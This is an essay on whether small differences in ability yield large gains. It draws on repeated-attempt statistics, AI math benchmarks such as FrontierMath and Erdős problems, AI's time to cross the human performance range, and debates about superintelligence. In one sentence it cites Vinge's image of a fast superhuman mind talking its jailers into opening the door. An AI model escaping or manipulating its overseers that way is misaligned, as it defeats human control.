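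Cumulative advantage explains many unequal careers. An early success brings a better post, more time and better collaborators, which lead to further success. This explanation fits Einstein's later fame better than his work in 1905, when he had a full-time job in the Swiss patent office. Training doesn't distinguish him much from his rivals either, since physics professors had at least as much. Training may matter more for mathematicians such as Grigori Perelman, who had specialized schooling in Russia and a perfect olympiad score before he proved the Poincaré conjecture.

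Choice of problem better explains part of the gap. One commenter thought that Einstein did not have much more raw brainpower than the average physicist and that his advantage was imagining theories that did not occur to others. The commenter added that breakthroughs also take a willingness to pursue risky or unfashionable ideas and to drop them when they fail. Another commenter recalled that Max Planck had introduced separate energy levels before Einstein but hadn't taken them seriously enough to see that he had found a new kind of physics.

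Readiness to take strange ideas seriously is hard to separate from ability, since judging which ones deserve it may be a large part of what makes a great scientist. John von Neumann, whom the post treats as Einstein's equal, reportedly envied Einstein's intuition for physics, while Einstein lacked von Neumann's mathematical skill. This looks more like a difference in kinds of strength than a small difference in a single ability with steeply rising returns.

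The first person to make a discovery gets nearly all the credit, even if someone else makes it only a year later, so a small lead in speed can produce a much larger lead in credit. Suppose that one mathematician needs ten years on average to solve a problem and a rival needs eleven, and that each might take about half a year more or less. The faster one will finish first about 92% of the time. Over a career of such races, a 10% lead in speed would earn the faster mathematician credit for more than ten times as many discoveries as the rival. Yet without the faster mathematician, the world would get each result only about a year later.

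One commenter on the post made this objection, suggesting that a small lead brings such large gains because the leader is at the frontier, where discoveries just beyond everyone else's reach have yet to be made. Another responded to the argument from Einstein by saying that if modest gains in intelligence were enough, today's much larger number of able scientists should have produced many more such breakthroughs. They concluded that the easy discoveries had gone and that the next ones need more intelligence than Einstein's did. Someone else answered that the right temperament may still be rare, so easy discoveries could remain.

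Separating a lead in credit from a lead in capability requires knowing how long others would have taken to make the same discovery. For the final equations of general relativity, the delay might have been short, because the mathematician David Hilbert was working on the same problem in November 1915. But Hilbert had heard Einstein lecture on it that summer, and might not have been working on it at all without him. With light quanta, Einstein was years ahead. Robert Millikan spent years on experiments that confirmed Einstein's predictions and still insisted that the theory had no sound basis. Millikan understood the idea well enough to test it, so even here other physicists could understand Einstein's reasoning, though most took a long time to accept his conclusion.

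## Whether time, numbers and repeated tries can replace ability

If other physicists would have thought of light quanta ten years after Einstein did, his extra ability saved ten years. If they would never have thought of them, no amount of their time could have replaced that ability. The same question applies to any threshold. Someone who fails at a problem might succeed with a thousand more attempts or a thousand colleagues, in which case crossing the threshold only takes more time or people.

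If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, 100,000 attempts will almost certainly produce at least one success, since the chance that they all fail is about 1 in 22,000. If each attempt has a 1 in a trillion chance, the same 100,000 attempts have only a 1 in ten million chance of producing a success. In either case, someone who watched a few dozen attempts would probably see only failures.

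If each attempt has a small chance p of success, an even chance of succeeding at least once takes about 0.69/p attempts, so repeated tries are an inefficient substitute for ability. Where each level of ability multiplies the odds by ten, each level that someone falls short multiplies the attempts needed by about ten. Someone six levels below even odds needs about 700,000 attempts, which a large profession might manage, but someone twelve levels below needs about 700 billion. Long chains of reasoning can require far more, since a chain of 1,000 steps with 90% accuracy per step succeeds about once in 10^46 attempts. Ability becomes a practical threshold where p falls faster than people can add attempts.

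The formula also holds only if attempts fail independently, which is doubtful for people who learned from the same textbooks. Suppose a thousand mathematicians each have an average chance of 1 in 1,000 of solving an open problem. If that chance is the same for every problem, together they will solve about 63% of them. If each mathematician's chance is instead 1 in 10 for 1% of the problems and zero for the rest, the average is the same, but together they will solve only 1%.

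### Faster minds and better minds

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge distinguished two ways of surpassing humans. He called a human-like mind running at very high speed "weakly superhuman". He thought even such a mind could be dangerous, because a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the jailers would eventually find a way to get them to open the door. Strong superhumanity would be more than speed. To explain the difference, he imagined running a dog's mind very fast and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?"

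Presumably it wouldn't. But the dog also has no language, so it can't write down what it learns for use centuries later. A mind somewhat less able than the best mathematicians has language, notation and libraries. The example is therefore good evidence that speed can't close a very large gap, but weak evidence about gaps as small as those among humans.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* added the number of minds to the comparison. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. Pablo and Leo, in *Quality superintelligence*, define the third kind, a quality superintelligence, as at least as fast as a typical human mind but qualitatively much more intelligent. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, explains that such a system could do intellectual tasks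 that humans can't do in practice.

Bostrom thought that each kind could eventually lead to the others. A large or fast enough group of human-level researchers might fail to prove a theorem but build a better mind that then proves it. In his terms, the three kinds differ in direct reach but have the same indirect reach. Indirect reach also requires a minimum level of ability, which the dog lacks because it can't begin to design a better mind. Today's AI researchers may already be above that minimum.

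According to *Superintelligence 5*, a single fast mind should usually do at least as well as a comparable group, because it doesn't have to divide up the task or communicate. Someone ten times faster would find a fact online in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would save much less. A group's main advantage is that its members know different things and approach problems differently. That variety also makes their attempts more independent, so a thousand varied mathematicians may achieve more than one mathematician given a thousand times as long.

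### What people have managed together

The best argument for time and numbers is that people have already gone far beyond what any individual could do. Multiplying two large numbers was awkward with Roman numerals, but modern numerals made it a school exercise, which raised p for everyone. About a hundred mathematicians also classified the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite symmetries, in a proof that runs to thousands of pages. The formula for repeated attempts doesn't describe such work, because each mathematician started from what the others had proved.

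But all those authors were able mathematicians. A hundred people who could not prove any of the pieces would not have finished the classification by working together. Bostrom also argued that human achievements owe much to better brains and not only to large societies, citing the skills of isolated hunter-gatherer bands.

A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* doubted that more scientists produce more major discoveries. Europe had fewer than 200 million people in 1700, only a tiny fraction of them intellectuals, and still produced Newton. Using four lists of significant advances, the commenter calculated that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the way science is organised, since the scientific community can't take in most of what it produces.

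Other participants thought that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The first experiments were fairly simple and led to a Nobel Prize. A few years later, a publishable experiment could involve stacking two perfect sheets with an insulating layer between them, attaching wires at exact positions and destroying the material underneath. The participant asked whether anyone really believed that science would advance as fast if there were only as many scientists as in 1700.

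That seems a good objection to the claim that adding people contributes nothing. The formula also predicts falling output per scientist if people solve the problems with a high p first, since each remaining problem then takes more attempts. The decline shows that it now takes more people to make up for a lack of ability, but it doesn't show that adding people has stopped working.

### Why repeated tries need a checker

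Repeated attempts help only if someone can tell which one succeeded. A chess player who picks moves at random will occasionally choose the move Carlsen would. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, the chance of matching him for 40 moves in a row is about 1 in 10^59. If a referee rejected each wrong move and let the player try again, getting all 40 right would take about 1,200 tries. But the referee would have to know Carlsen's moves, and so would need the ability the player lacks.

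Mathematics is unusual because checking a proof doesn't require the ability to find one. The proof assistant Lean can confirm a proof by applying fixed rules, even if nobody had known how to find it. Few other fields have a comparable way to check work. A computer can run a program on test cases, but a person has to read and judge a new theory of the French Revolution, and reading 100,000 such theories would take longer than writing a good one.

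Human checking is slow even in mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe a project called First Proof, in which AI systems attempted ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. Thirty experts refereed the 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each. Experts could not check thousands of attempts per problem this way.

Before Lean, the alternative was to choose problems whose answer is an object that a computer can test, such as a graph or a polynomial. Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, points out that the vast majority of open problems instead call for a proof of a general statement. Lean can check such proofs, but the AI must first write them in Lean, which may be harder than finding the argument. In an extreme example from Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), one of that year's AI proofs took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical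 language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that Lean's library did not yet contain.

### Ten thousand tries per problem

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave language models of the time repeated attempts at each problem and measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt was right. On a set of mathematics problems, the coverage of a small Llama model rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. But there was no Lean check to identify the right attempts, so the researchers had to choose a final answer another way. With the methods they tried, such as choosing the most common answer, the share of problems answered correctly rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. For most of the problems these methods got wrong, at least one attempt was right.

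When a program could check the attempts, weaker models sometimes beat stronger ones by making more of them. On a set of real software faults, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best system with a single attempt fixed 43%. Repeated attempts could also be cheaper. In one comparison, five attempts by the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the faults for $10.80 in total, while one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51.

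Brown and colleagues also plotted coverage against the logarithm of the number of attempts. The curves for models from the same family had similar shapes but were shifted sideways. A sideways shift on this graph means that the weaker model needs a fixed multiple of the stronger model's attempts to reach the same coverage, which is what we would expect if the weaker model could solve the same problems and only needed more attempts.

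The exception was the Pythia family, whose eight models all solved none of the competitive programming problems, even after 10,000 attempts at each. Brown and colleagues suspected that Pythia had seen too little code in training. On the same problems, repeated attempts raised the share solved by the small Gemma-2B model from 0.02% to 7.1%. If Gemma-2B had had a 0.02% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, it would have solved about 86% of them in 10,000 attempts, so its chance on most of them must have been far lower.

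*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains this pattern. On any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as attempts increase. Across a whole set, coverage rises much more slowly, because the set contains many problems with a very small chance of being solved on any one attempt. After the first few attempts, the problems still unsolved are mostly these hard ones, so each further attempt adds less.

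Harder mathematics showed the same slowdown. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), the research organisation Epoch AI had GPT-5 attempt each of 290 difficult problems with known answers 32 times. GPT-5 solved 29% in a single run and 46% in at least one of the 32. Going from one attempt to two added 5.4 percentage points, while going from 16 to 32 added 1.5. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 would never get past 50%, however many attempts it made. It then randomly chose ten of the problems GPT-5 had not solved and had it try each another 100 times. GPT-5 solved none of them.

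Epoch AI noted that such failures are consistent with either no chance of success or a small one. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, it needs about 709 attempts for an even chance of solving the problem. With 132 attempts, the number made on each of the ten problems, its chance of at least one success would be only about 12%.

Using different models added more than repeating GPT-5. Across all runs of all models, 57% of the problems were solved at least once, and Epoch AI estimated a ceiling below 70% for this share. ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web, solved 14 problems that nothing else had, while GPT-5's 32 runs contributed only one. People also do better when their results are pooled. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* puts human performance in a competition at about 35%, counting a question as solved if any of eight teams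 solved it. Epoch AI considers this too generous for comparison with a model's single attempt.

Better models have since passed the estimated ceiling. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog, reports scores of about 87% for the leading models by June 2026. Some of the gain came from correcting faulty problems that had caused right answers to be marked wrong. Even so, new models released over a few months seem to have reached scores that the old ones would not have reached with many more attempts.

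### Whether training adds ability or makes success likelier

Some of the progress in new models may come from a higher chance of success per attempt on problems that older models could already solve occasionally. Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Yue and colleagues argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) that this mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with enough attempts the original models caught up and often solved more problems.

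Wen and colleagues replied the same year that a model with many attempts can reach the right final number through faulty reasoning. When they also required the reasoning to be right, the trained models kept their advantage. Liu and colleagues reported in *ProRL* (2025) that much longer training produced solutions to some tasks on which the original model had failed in every attempt. The models in this dispute were small by today's standards, so the results are weak evidence about the newest systems. Raising p from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2 is a large gain in capability even if training adds no new ideas, especially where nobody can check 10,000 answers.

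### Paying for longer attempts

More time on one attempt can also help. Adamczewski's *OEIS Open* consists of 492 open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, such as the primes. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 30% with $50 of computation per conjecture. Claude Fable 5 settled 44% of a random sample of 100 with $200 per conjecture. The share settled rose by about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending, and Adamczewski found no clear plateau.

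If that rate held from 44% to 100%, the budget would have to reach about $80 million per conjecture. Most of these conjectures have probably received little attention from mathematicians, so many may have been unsolved only because few people had tried. Spending $50 on such a problem could be the first serious attempt at it more than a replacement for ability.

### Sixty-eight Erdős problems

Epoch AI's test of September 2026 used problems that people had tried much harder to solve. They came from the hundreds of questions that the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős posed. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues these questions, had 652 open ones on his website and selected those he considered the most interesting and apparently difficult. A problem qualified only if its solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Epoch AI turned his selection into 68 conjectures in Lean.

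Each AI model had one attempt per conjecture, with $300 of computation and 72 hours. It could use mathematical software and a collection of 476,000 papers, but had no internet access or human help. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Epoch AI also tried Astra less systematically, with larger budgets and different set-ups. Epoch AI confirms that Astra solved five problems across all attempts, which together cost more than $220,000. In the table, a graph means a set of points with lines joining some of them.

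| Problem | Astra's result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: how large must the numbers in a set be if all its subsets have different sums? | Disproved Erdős's conjecture | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74: can a graph need infinitely many colours if its small parts nearly need only two? | Disproved the conjecture that it always can | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126: how many different primes divide the sums of pairs from a set? | Proved a much stronger bound than Erdős asked for | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
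| 548: does a graph with enough lines contain every tree of a given size? | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571: can the limit on lines in a graph that avoids some pattern grow at any given rational power from 1 up to 2? | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra also disproved problem 1 in the official run, which would have brought its official score to three, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it because its true cost was $405. Epoch AI didn't yet know Astra's prices, so it metered the run at those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. The costs of the failed attempts were understated in the same way and were really $545 to $572 each.

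Problems 74 and 126 are the best evidence of a steep rise in capability. Astra solved them in all ten attempts, for less than $300 each time, while the other four models failed at both, in eight attempts altogether. If those models had had an even chance on each attempt, the probability of eight failures would have been 1 in 256. Astra also appears to have found three distinct arguments for each problem, so its success did not depend on one lucky idea. The chance of solving these two problems seems to have risen from well below half with the older models to near certainty with Astra.

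But these two problems stand out because Astra solved them. If all five models had been equally good, both official successes would have gone to Astra about 4% of the time. One attempt per model is also far too few to show that the older models had no chance, since a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts would almost always fail on both.

Repeated attempts solved problems 1, 548 and 571, which a single attempt would probably have missed. But the additional attempts cost more than ten times the official run's nominal budget of about $20,000, and they raised the number of solved problems only from two to five. Some of that money went on solving problems 74 and 126 again.

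Astra never solved the others, though Epoch AI completed 172 attempts on 56 of them, about three per problem. These failures rule out a one-in-three chance of success per attempt on every problem, but not a one-in-a-hundred chance, under which all 172 attempts would fail about 18% of the time. At that rate, 300 attempts per problem would solve about 95% of them and cost roughly $9 million at the price of Astra's failed official attempts. If the chance were one in a trillion, the same number of attempts would almost certainly solve none. The results are consistent with both rates, so they don't show whether these problems were beyond Astra or just expensive to solve. Some attempts may also have failed because of the difficulty of writing a proof in Lean.

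Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that by 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions from some source, many of them in a large release of AI proofs by OpenAI. So at least twelve problems that Astra had failed to solve in Epoch AI's September results were solved within two months. We don't know how many attempts each solution took, so we can't tell how much of the progress came from a better model and how much from more attempts.

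## How long AI took to pass from weak to best human level

If AI improved at a steady pace, the time it took to get from weak to best human performance would be proportional to the gap between them. DragonGod used this argument against the drawing that puts the village idiot next to Einstein, as if the gap were small. In draughts, chess and Go, AI took years to decades to get from the level of dumb humans to beating the best, and DragonGod expected the same for driving. Generative art seemed to be an exception.

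AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, looks like a counterexample because it went from random moves to superhuman play within hours by playing against itself. DragonGod did not count those hours because other programs had reached the level of weak human players decades earlier. But those decades include the time researchers needed to invent the method. AlphaZero's method stayed the same and only the amount of training changed, so its training time is closer to a measure of the human range itself. DragonGod conceded that such leaps may be the better guide to how fast future systems will cross that range.

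### Four games and a set of pictures

In 2020, AI Impacts estimated when AI had entered and left the human range on several tasks.

| Task | Years from first attempt to beginner level | Years from beginner to top human level | Years of further progress by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 0 | about 49 (1957–2006) | 14 |
| English draughts | about 4 | about 38 (1956–1994) | 13, until perfect play in 2007 |
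| Go | under 19 | over 30 (before 1987–2017) | 3 |
| StarCraft | about 0 | about 20 (1998–2018) | 2 |
| ImageNet pictures | at least 14 | 3 (2012–2015) | 5 |

The end points are rough. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts the period with a program rated about 800, the level of a human beginner, but that rating comes from a graph whose sources AI Impacts could not find. It ends the period when the program Rybka 1.2 reached 2902, above any human rating before or since. That rating came from a list of computer programs and may not be comparable with human ratings. Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov is not used as the end point, because winning one match does not make a player stronger overall.

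For draughts, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) measures the time up to a match that the program Chinook won by default. Chinook drew six games with the champion Marion Tinsley before illness forced him to withdraw, and it never beat him. For Go, Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, relies on informed guesses about the early programs and measures the time up to AlphaGo's victory over the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, uses as the end point the defeat of a strong professional who was about 13th in that year's championship standings, so AI may not yet have passed the best human.

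ImageNet is a collection of pictures that people or programs have to sort into categories, with five guesses per picture. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) estimates that AI took three years to cross the human range. The lower end of that range is the median score of five people who tried the task without practice, 81% right. The upper end is the score of the better of two people who had practised, 94.9% right. Both ends are arbitrary. There is no world champion at sorting pictures, and one might do much better than 94.9%. The worst of the five unpractised people got 74% right, slightly more than the best program of 2010, so starting from that score could lengthen the crossing to nearly five years.

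AI spent most of its time on each game in the table inside the human range, which seems to support DragonGod. But people invented these games and play them because some players are much better than others. The chess scale has no room for the long stretch below humans in Yudkowsky's drawing, because nothing below the level of a human beginner plays chess at all, and the first complete chess program was apparently already at that level. Pictures leave plenty of room below humans, and there AI took at least 14 years to reach the human range and three to cross it.

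The apparent pace of progress in image recognition also depends on the scale used. In *Performance Trends in AI*, the blogger srconstantin (2017) first concluded that progress was slowing, then withdrew the claim because accuracy gains must shrink as a program nears 100%. Measured by the logarithm of the error rate, progress from 2010 to 2016 was roughly linear, with a jump into the human range in 2012, when researchers introduced deep learning.

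For many other tasks, nobody recorded when AI reached weak human level. An independent researcher tried in *AI Performance on Human Tasks* to answer AI Impacts' question for more tasks, but largely gave up for practical reasons, including that developers test some programs only against experts.

### From school problems to olympiad gold

A starting date for mathematics is hard to choose, since calculators beat everyone at arithmetic long ago. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that Alexander Wei, a researcher at OpenAI, ordered four tests by how long a problem takes the best humans. School word problems take about 0.1 minutes, a harder set of high-school problems 1 minute, the American contest AIME 10 minutes and the International Mathematical Olympiad 100 minutes. Wei's colleague Noam Brown recalled that AI companies were still testing new models on the school word problems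 in 2024 (Willison, 2025).

Another OpenAI researcher, Sheryl Hsu, said that AI went from 12% on the AIME to olympiad gold in about 15 months. Most adults would probably score below 12% on the AIME, so those months cover only the upper part of the human range.

At the 2024 olympiad, Google's specialised system AlphaProof solved four of the six problems and got 28 points out of 42, enough for silver, though it took longer than the contestants were allowed. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked its answers. In 2025, general language models from Google and OpenAI each solved the first five problems within the time limit and got 35 points, exactly the threshold for gold. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) notes that only Google had officially entered, and that the olympiad's graders certified its score. OpenAI had three former medallists mark each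 proof and counted a score only when all three agreed. It also published the proofs for anyone to check. Only OpenAI's own statement supports its claim that the model had no special training for the olympiad.

The mathematician Terence Tao warned against comparing such results with students' results, or with each other, when companies don't disclose their methods in advance. A team of students who would not reliably win bronze might reliably win gold if they had several days per problem, worked together and submitted only their best answers.

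The higher score in 2025 doesn't show that AI had learned to solve harder problems. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rated the difficulty of the five solved problems between 5 and 25 and the unsolved one 50, according to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025). AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 the year before. A system that could solve every problem rated up to 25 would therefore have scored 35 points in 2025, the same as one that could solve every problem rated up to 45. Epoch AI thought the real advance was in reliability, since the models had one submission per problem and left no logical gaps in five proofs.

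The same problem can also differ in difficulty for humans and machines. The first problem was the easiest for people, who can show in one sentence that removing a line from the figure leaves a smaller version of the same puzzle. The models needed paragraphs of algebra to prove this.

A gold medal is also below the best human level. The two models' score put them at the 92nd percentile of contestants, and several students had perfect scores. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, recalled that when he arrived at university with an olympiad gold medal, he could not have helped any of the researchers there.

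### The bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky

The result settled a public bet between Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put the chance that an AI would win gold at one of the olympiads from 2022 to 2025 at less than 8%, and the chance that one would solve the hardest problem at less than 4%. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16% or higher. Other forecasters' median date for the first AI gold moved from 2043 in July 2021 to 2029 a year later and 2026 by July 2024. A prediction market on the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, stood at 45% at one point before it resolved.

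Christiano conceded after the 2025 results, and the market resolved to yes. His forecast about the hardest problem did better, since neither company's model solved problem 6.

Their wider disagreement was about whether AI would improve gradually and predictably or in sudden leaps, and one bet is weak evidence about that. Yudkowsky had given gold a 16% chance and Christiano 8%, so someone who trusted them equally beforehand should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. Without a gold, the same person should have trusted Christiano about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky (0.92 divided by 0.84). If we take his 16% at face value, Yudkowsky also thought that gold would probably not happen.

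In 2022 Christiano wrote that a gold medal would raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", in which AI advances extremely fast, from 30% to 50%. That is a big change, given that he also described the event as mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. He pointed out that machine theorem proving had hardly any trend to extrapolate and few people had invested in it, so a sudden advance there would not refute gradual progress in crowded fields.

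Before the 2025 olympiad, he called his early forecasts a classic case of overestimating how hard the tasks in one's own field are for a machine. He had also let Yudkowsky pick the question on which they disagreed most. Still, public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. The bet is therefore some evidence that he underestimated AI, but it is hardly evidence about how far apart humans are in ability, because both men were predicting a date, which depended on how hard companies tried.

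### Fourteen months on FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, originally had 50 research-level problems, which mathematicians wrote and kept mostly private. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a model submits a short program that returns its answer, and a computer checks whether the answer is correct without grading the reasoning.

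The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%. In Epoch AI's later tests, GPT-5 Pro scored 13%, Gemini 3 Pro 19% and GPT-5.2 Pro 31%. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reports that Epoch AI tested GPT-5.2 Pro by entering the problems by hand on the ChatGPT website. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* then reported 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and solved the last one that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to the Chinese news report *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (量子位, 2026). OpenAI's own announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims 98%.

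OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has the statements and solutions of 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4. It could in principle have trained its models on them, but GPT-5.4 Pro solved only 25% of those 28, compared with 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI withheld. The difference may be due to chance, but it gives no sign that this model was trained on the problems OpenAI had.

The corrections explain some of the rise. In June, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7 (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). If the faults in all 19 had caused right answers to be marked wrong, a perfect model would have scored only 62% on the old set, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 18 correct answers would have been about 60% of the sound problems. The rise from GPT-5.4 Pro to Astra could then have been from about 60% to 97.6%, which is still large but much smaller than a rise from 38%.

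### What the calendar leaves out

Calendar time measures the width of the human range only if the inputs to AI grow steadily. If the range corresponds to a 60-fold increase in training compute, as estimated earlier, AI would take about 12 years to cross it with compute doubling every two years, but only about three with compute quadrupling every year. Even a 4,000-fold increase, the highest plausible value in that estimate, would take only 24 years at the slower rate, and chess took twice that. Either chess has an unusually wide human range, or something other than computing power slowed the programs.

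The AlphaZero run suggests that AI's slow progress in Go was partly due to the method. Researchers took decades to find a method that let a machine learn the game in hours. Running the old method for longer would not have shown how quickly a machine could learn it.

AI's last 15 months of progress to olympiad gold depended partly on a large increase in thinking time. Brown said that OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, thought for seconds, whereas the model that won gold thought for hours. That is thousands of times longer, and computation may have risen even more if the newer model also followed many lines of thought at once. This computation was spent on answering, so it can't be converted into a multiple of training compute. Google also trained its model on proofs and gave it a collection of good solutions to study.

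Progress was slower in diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, a type of eye damage that doctors identify from pictures of the back of the eye. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* estimates that automated systems started just below expert level and took about ten years to reach it. That is three times as long as AI took to cross the whole human range on ImageNet. The difference is more likely due to fewer people working on eye scans, or a shortage of good training data, than to a wider gap in ability. The standard is also harder to meet, because researchers usually grade a diagnosis against the pooled opinion of several experts, who don't always agree.

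So the 49 years AI took in chess don't show that the range of human ability is wider there than in mathematics, and its rapid progress in mathematics doesn't show that mathematicians are close together in ability. Comparing the two ranges would require data on AI crossing both at a similar rate of investment, or better, on models that differ only in training compute.

### Similar problems or a steep threshold

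If a test's problems are all equally hard, a moderate rise in ability can lift the score from near zero to near full marks, so such a leap doesn't by itself show a threshold. Suppose again that each step in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. If all the problems are equally hard, the score rises from 5% to 97.6% in about 2.9 steps. If their difficulties are spread evenly over ten steps, the same rise takes almost ten.

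Tier 4 is probably closer to the first case. Its problems were meant to be too hard for the AI of 2025 but solvable by a specialist, which leaves a fairly narrow band of mathematics. FrontierMath as a whole covers a wider range. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the lower tiers as running from undergraduate to advanced graduate problems.

If each problem had a steep threshold, where a model's chance of solving it jumped from nil to near certainty, a model would solve the same problems every time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs but eight in total, so it solved only four of them both times. The two runs used different set-ups, which may explain part of the difference.

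GPT-5.4 had a similar result on a problem by the Polish mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, solving it once in 11 attempts, according to The News International's *AI cracks two-decade-old math problem, shocks mathematician*. We would expect a success rate near 9% partway up a smooth curve, although one success in 11 is also compatible with a true rate of 1% or 40%. These cases point to soft thresholds, with success becoming more likely from one model to the next.

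A full score shows only that AI can solve problems as hard as those on the test. Astra solved nearly everything in Tier 4, but only two of the 68 open Erdős problems in its official run. Problems that everyone who tried has failed to solve may be much harder than problems whose authors already know the answer, and neither test has many problems of intermediate difficulty.

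## Arguments about what lies above the best humans

Test scores don't yet show what a mind somewhat more capable than the best mathematicians could do, so people argue about it from evolution, physics, philosophy and games. Some think minds could be far more capable than the best humans, while others expect the returns to intelligence to flatten near the level of the best humans. The physicist David Deutsch thinks people have already crossed the last threshold that matters, and the philosopher Colin McGinn thinks there are some truths humans can't understand.

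### Room above the human brain

It would be odd for intelligence to reach a limit at the human level. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues that there is no known reason why improving a mind should suddenly become much harder just after it reaches that level. Bostrom goes further in *Superintelligence*, suggesting that humans are probably about the stupidest species that could have started a technological civilisation, and that they did so because they were the first able to, not because they had become as clever as possible.

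Yudkowsky's main evidence comes from evolution. If each improvement in hominid brains had been ten times harder than the last, the step from Homo erectus to Homo sapiens should have taken about ten times as long as the step from Australopithecus to Homo erectus, but it didn't. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzees', and Yudkowsky attributes most of the difference in ability to better organisation. He also thinks the human mind is badly designed for abstract work, since most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads.

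The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because selection for intelligence probably grew stronger as hominids evolved. We would expect steady progress under growing selection pressure if each step was harder than the last. Yudkowsky takes this into account and still finds no sign of diminishing returns. But hominids needed their brains for making tools and outwitting each other, and nobody knows how closely progress in those tasks matches progress in mathematics.

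Genetic differences among living people give another reason to expect that intelligence can go well beyond the best humans. A comment on Econlib's *Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky’s debate on the future of superintelligence* points out that many genetic variants affect intelligence and nobody has all the helpful ones. Suppose that 1,000 variants each add the same small amount, and that everyone has an even chance of having each one. The average person then has 500, with a standard deviation of about 16. Even the luckiest of eight billion people would have only about 600, so most of the possible gain would never have occurred in anyone.

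This calculation assumes that the effects keep adding up. A variant that helps an ordinary brain may do nothing for an exceptional one, or may require too much energy. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* responds to such objections by arguing that the trade-offs in evolved brains don't limit artificial minds. A data centre, for example, doesn't have to fit inside a skull or get its energy from food.

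So better minds than ours are probably possible, but it is unclear how much more they would discover. Yudkowsky himself describes an "intelligence fizzle", in which results grow only as the logarithm of effort. A million copies of John von Neumann would then achieve only six times as much as ten copies, and their work would be less interesting than the original's because the easy discoveries have already been made. He replies that evolution made large gains in intelligence without exponentially increasing effort. That is a good argument about building minds, but the easy results in mathematics could still run out faster than minds improve.

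### Tasks with a ceiling

Some tasks certainly have a ceiling. Computers already play perfect draughts, and no mind could beat them. The economics writer Noah Smith, on his blog Noahpinion, considers whether much of what people do is similarly limited. If intelligence is the ability to extract information from data, even an unlimited mind can't extract more than the data contain.

In chaotic systems such as the weather, small measurement errors grow exponentially. If errors in a forecast doubled every two days, measuring the atmosphere ten times as accurately would extend a useful forecast by only about 6.6 days, and a thousand times as accurately by about 20. Once the weather model was right, a more intelligent forecaster could not extend the forecast further without better measurements.

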